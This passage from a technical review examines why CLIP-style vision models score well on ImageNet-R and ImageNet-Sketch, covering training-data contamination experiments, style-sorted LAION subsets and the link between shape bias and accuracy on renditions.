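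ImageNet-Sketch leaves more room for improvement, since the best models still get more than a fifth of it wrong. But its top scores have also barely changed since 2022, and by the same estimate at least 5.6% of its labels are wrong. A one-point difference between two large models could depend on which model's predictions happen to match more of the wrong labels.

At every size, SigLIP 2 beats Perception Encoder on both sets of renditions but does worse on ImageNet-A. Accuracy on renditions therefore still doesn't fully predict accuracy on difficult photographs. The two teams used different collections of web images, which may partly explain the difference, but their training methods also differ.

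The newest models have not changed these scores much. *MoE-ViE* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reported 89.9% on ImageNet-R for a base-size model, between the two scores in the table, and left ImageNet-Sketch out of its main comparison. *IronViT* (2026) still uses both datasets. Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 had the best zero-shot averages in its tests.

Captions also seem unnecessary for a high score. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a model that learned from images alone, after which a final classifier was trained on ImageNet's photographs. The model scored about 10 points higher on ImageNet-R and about 6 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch than its predecessor, DINOv2, and roughly matched SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder under the same test.

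Networks can learn different amounts from the same pictures, so exposure to renditions doesn't determine the score by itself. Zhang and colleagues trained several designs on one collection for the same number of image views. A small transformer that cuts each picture into 32-pixel patches classified 73.7% of ImageNet-R correctly. Giving it a larger choice of specialised subnetworks raised this to 80.0%, with about the same computation per picture. A larger transformer with 16-pixel patches reached 90.5%. Bolya and colleagues also kept the training pictures fixed, and found that higher resolution, larger batches and stronger augmentation all raised average accuracy over six test sets, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

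### Removing pictures that resemble the test images

Web collections can contain the test images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures, and found near-duplicates of 1,553 ImageNet-Sketch drawings (3.1%) and 297 ImageNet-R images (1%). ImageNet's training set had near-duplicates of only 18 ImageNet-Sketch drawings and 104 ImageNet-R images.

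Similarity here means the cosine similarity between the numbers that a trained CLIP model computes for two pictures, which reflects both content and style. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified about 69% of the sketches that had a near-copy in the collection, but only 35% of those whose closest picture had a similarity of 0.38.

That is only a correlation, since unusual drawings may be harder for any model. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed similar pictures and trained CLIP again from scratch. Their aim was a web collection no closer to the test set than ImageNet is. For each test image t_i, they found its similarity to the closest ImageNet training picture:

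$$s_i=\max_{z\in\text{ImageNet}} s(t_i,z)$$

They then deleted every web picture x for which s(t_i, x) was greater than s_i for at least one test image. Suppose a test sketch of an elephant has a similarity of 0.6 to the closest ImageNet picture. They would delete a web drawing of an elephant with a similarity of 0.8 to the sketch, but keep a drawing of a horse with a similarity of 0.5, unless it was too close to another test image.

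The researchers started with about 200 million LAION pictures, after removing duplicates within the collection, and added ImageNet's training photographs. The table shows what they then removed and the resulting zero-shot accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32, in per cent.

| Web pictures removed | Number removed | Photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 72.9 | 50.2 |
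| Too close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 69.5 | 46.9 |
| Too close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 69.4 | 44.8 |
| Too close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 67.9 | 44.1 |

Removing 8.3 million pictures from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 5.4 points, to 44.8%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on photographs, would be expected to get about 14% of the sketches right. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close resemblance to the test images explains only a small part of CLIP's success, and that the scale and diversity of its training data help it learn more general features.

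Another of their results fits less easily with the idea that diversity is what matters. They discarded the half of the 200 million pictures least similar to ImageNet-Sketch, without adding ImageNet's photographs. The model trained on the remaining 100 million got 50.2% of the sketches right, compared with 48.6% for the model trained on all 200 million, so including the less similar half did not improve accuracy on this test set.

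### Sorting web pictures by style

Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged that deleting a drawing of an elephant leaves drawings of other things in the collection. To remove all renditions, they needed a program that could recognise them. A year later, Mayilvahanan and a partly different team published *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, which was based on such a program.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues first hand-labelled 19,000 random pictures from the 200 million as natural, rendition or ambiguous, using the same texture-based rule as for the test sets. Ambiguous pictures included sculptures among real objects and tattoos with a lot of visible skin. They used 13,000 of the labelled pictures to train two classifiers, one to pick out natural pictures and one to pick out renditions, and kept the other 6,000 for adjusting and testing the classifiers.

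They wanted clean collections more than complete ones, so they set each classifier to accept a picture only when it was very confident. On the pictures used for adjustment, 98% of those accepted were correct, but the classifiers missed more than half of the pictures they should have accepted. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million natural pictures, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. The other 64% of the pictures were in neither collection.

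The researchers then trained CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on four collections of 57 million pictures each. One was LAION-Natural, and in two others renditions replaced 13 million or 16 million of the natural pictures. The fourth was a random sample of the 200 million. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on the cleaned test sets, five of natural pictures and seven of renditions. The rendition sets are ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five from DomainNet.

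| Training pictures | Natural test pictures | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random web sample | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Replacing less than a quarter of the natural pictures with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural pictures by less than a point. Accuracy on the original, uncleaned renditions rose almost as much, from 22.0% to 40.5%.

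This is the best evidence available that CLIP recognises renditions largely because it has trained on them. The network, the training method and the number of pictures were the same each time. The model trained without renditions was still weak on drawings, even with 57 million photographs and similar pictures, about 44 times as many as in ImageNet's training set. The researchers also compared models trained on natural pictures with models trained on random web samples using smaller collections, down to 4 million pictures. At every size, the model trained on natural pictures was only about 40% as accurate as the other on most of the cleaned rendition sets.

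All of these models are weak by current standards, though, and the largest collections of 2025 are about a hundred times bigger than theirs. The ratio stayed steady from 4 to 57 million pictures, which suggests the result would hold at larger scales, but nobody has trained a model of Perception Encoder's size without renditions. The researchers also didn't control which objects appeared in each style. If web users draw elephants more often than radiators, adding renditions changes the mix of objects as well as the style.

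Experiments with different mixtures of natural pictures and renditions show how few renditions a model needs. Models trained on the random web sample, which contained 4.5 to 8 million renditions by the classifiers' estimates, did nearly as well as those trained on the collection with 13 million, though the sample's many ambiguous pictures may also have helped. When the researchers added renditions to a fixed set of natural pictures, models that started with more natural pictures needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. Training on natural pictures therefore helps models recognise renditions, but adding a rendition helps much more than adding a natural picture.

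The paper is inconsistent about the best mixture. Its text recommends one to three natural pictures per rendition, while a figure caption recommends one to three renditions per natural picture, so equal numbers would satisfy both.

### Why the conclusions differ

CLIP's accuracy fell by a few points when a 2023 experiment removed the training pictures most similar to the test images. In a 2024 experiment that removed all renditions from the training data, its accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. The 2024 paper presents this result as a direct challenge to the earlier one, but the two are compatible because the experiments removed different pictures.

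Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their style classifiers on the 2023 collection, from which pictures close to any of the six test sets had been removed. At least 6.4% of the remaining pictures, about 12 million, were renditions. The model was therefore still trained on millions of renditions, though not the ones most similar to the test images.

Together, the results suggest that CLIP needs training on drawings in general more than on drawings that closely match the test images. It might learn what elephants look like from photographs and how people draw animals from sketches of horses and dogs, and then combine the two. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023, but their method could not settle it because it would have left in the training data any drawing of an elephant that looked different enough from the test sketches. A direct test would delete every rendition of some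 classes, keep the renditions of all the others, and check whether the model still recognised drawings of the classes with no renditions. If it did, training on renditions would not fully explain CLIP's success.

The 2023 conclusion about scale and diversity was stronger than the evidence supported, because the web-trained model and the ImageNet-trained network it was compared with differed in the number of training images, their variety and the share that were renditions. The later experiment held the number of images fixed and varied the share of renditions, and most of the advantage on renditions depended on that share.

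### Shape bias in large models

Training on renditions could also make a model rely more on shape. A model that has to match real elephants, plush elephants and cartoon elephants to the same word can't depend on wrinkled grey skin. Web renditions would then make texture a poor clue, as Stylized-ImageNet does, and high shape bias and high accuracy on renditions would both result from training on renditions.

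Some large models have both a strong shape bias and high accuracy on renditions. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani and colleagues (2023) measured a shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, a Google transformer trained on billions of labelled pictures, compared with 96% for people and 22% for ResNet-50. Bolya and colleagues list a zero-shot version of ViT-22B with 96.0% accuracy on ImageNet-R. Among the models Burgert and colleagues tested by weakening one cue at a time in photographs, CLIP's transformer came closest to people.

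But shape bias can rise without new training pictures. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, used image generators as classifiers. They added noise to a picture, had the generator remove it once for each class caption, and chose the caption that gave the best reconstruction. Google's generator Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, higher than people's. Imagen was trained on web pictures, but the noise may have mattered more. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the same kind of noise, its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%.

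*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. Changing only the prompt, with the same training data and network weights, moved shape bias from as low as 49% to as high as 72%. A single shape-bias score for such a model therefore depends partly on the prompt.

It is plausible but unproven that the training data raised both shape bias and accuracy on renditions. ViT-22B differs from ResNet-50 in its size, design, training method and training images, and any of these could have raised its shape bias. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, shape bias and accuracy on renditions often did not rise together.

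The CLIP models from the 2024 experiment would allow a much cleaner test. They share a design and training method and differ mainly in whether their training images included renditions. Neither of Mayilvahanan's papers measured their use of shape. Researchers could run the cue-conflict test on them, as well as Burgert and colleagues' tests, which use smoothed or shuffled photographs and no drawings. If the models trained with renditions also classified smoothed photographs more accurately, learning from renditions would have reduced their reliance on texture in general. If they improved only on drawings, they would have learned additional styles but still relied on texture in photographs.

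The accuracy figures alone can't show which of these possibilities is right, partly because Mayilvahanan and colleagues' sorting rule selected natural pictures for their fine texture. Texture was therefore a useful clue almost everywhere in LAION-Natural, and adding renditions both introduced a new style and made it more useful to learn other clues.

### What the scores mean for these models

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch measure how well a network trained on ImageNet recognises objects in styles that were almost absent from its training data. CLIP and its successors were trained on images in these styles, so mostly only the individual pictures are new to them. Their scores therefore measure how well they have learned a kind of picture that was in their training data, much as ResNet-50's accuracy on the ImageNet validation photographs does.

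Memorised test images add little to CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch. If 3.1% of the sketches have near-duplicates in its training data and CLIP classifies 69% of those correctly, leaving them out would lower its accuracy by about 0.6 points.

The scores are still useful to someone who needs a program that recognises toys and cartoons, however it learned to. They can also reveal damage from later training, as when fitting CLIP to photographs made it worse at sketches. They can't predict how the model would handle a style that is rare on the web, and comparing CLIP's 69.2% with a ResNet's 39.8% doesn't show which one generalises better from photographs.

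Answering that question requires knowing what the model trained on. LAION is public, so anyone can sort its images to find the renditions. SigLIP 2's training images come from WebLI, a private Google collection, so outside researchers can measure the model's accuracy on renditions but can't check how many it learned from. Hendrycks and colleagues had the same difficulty with Instagram images.
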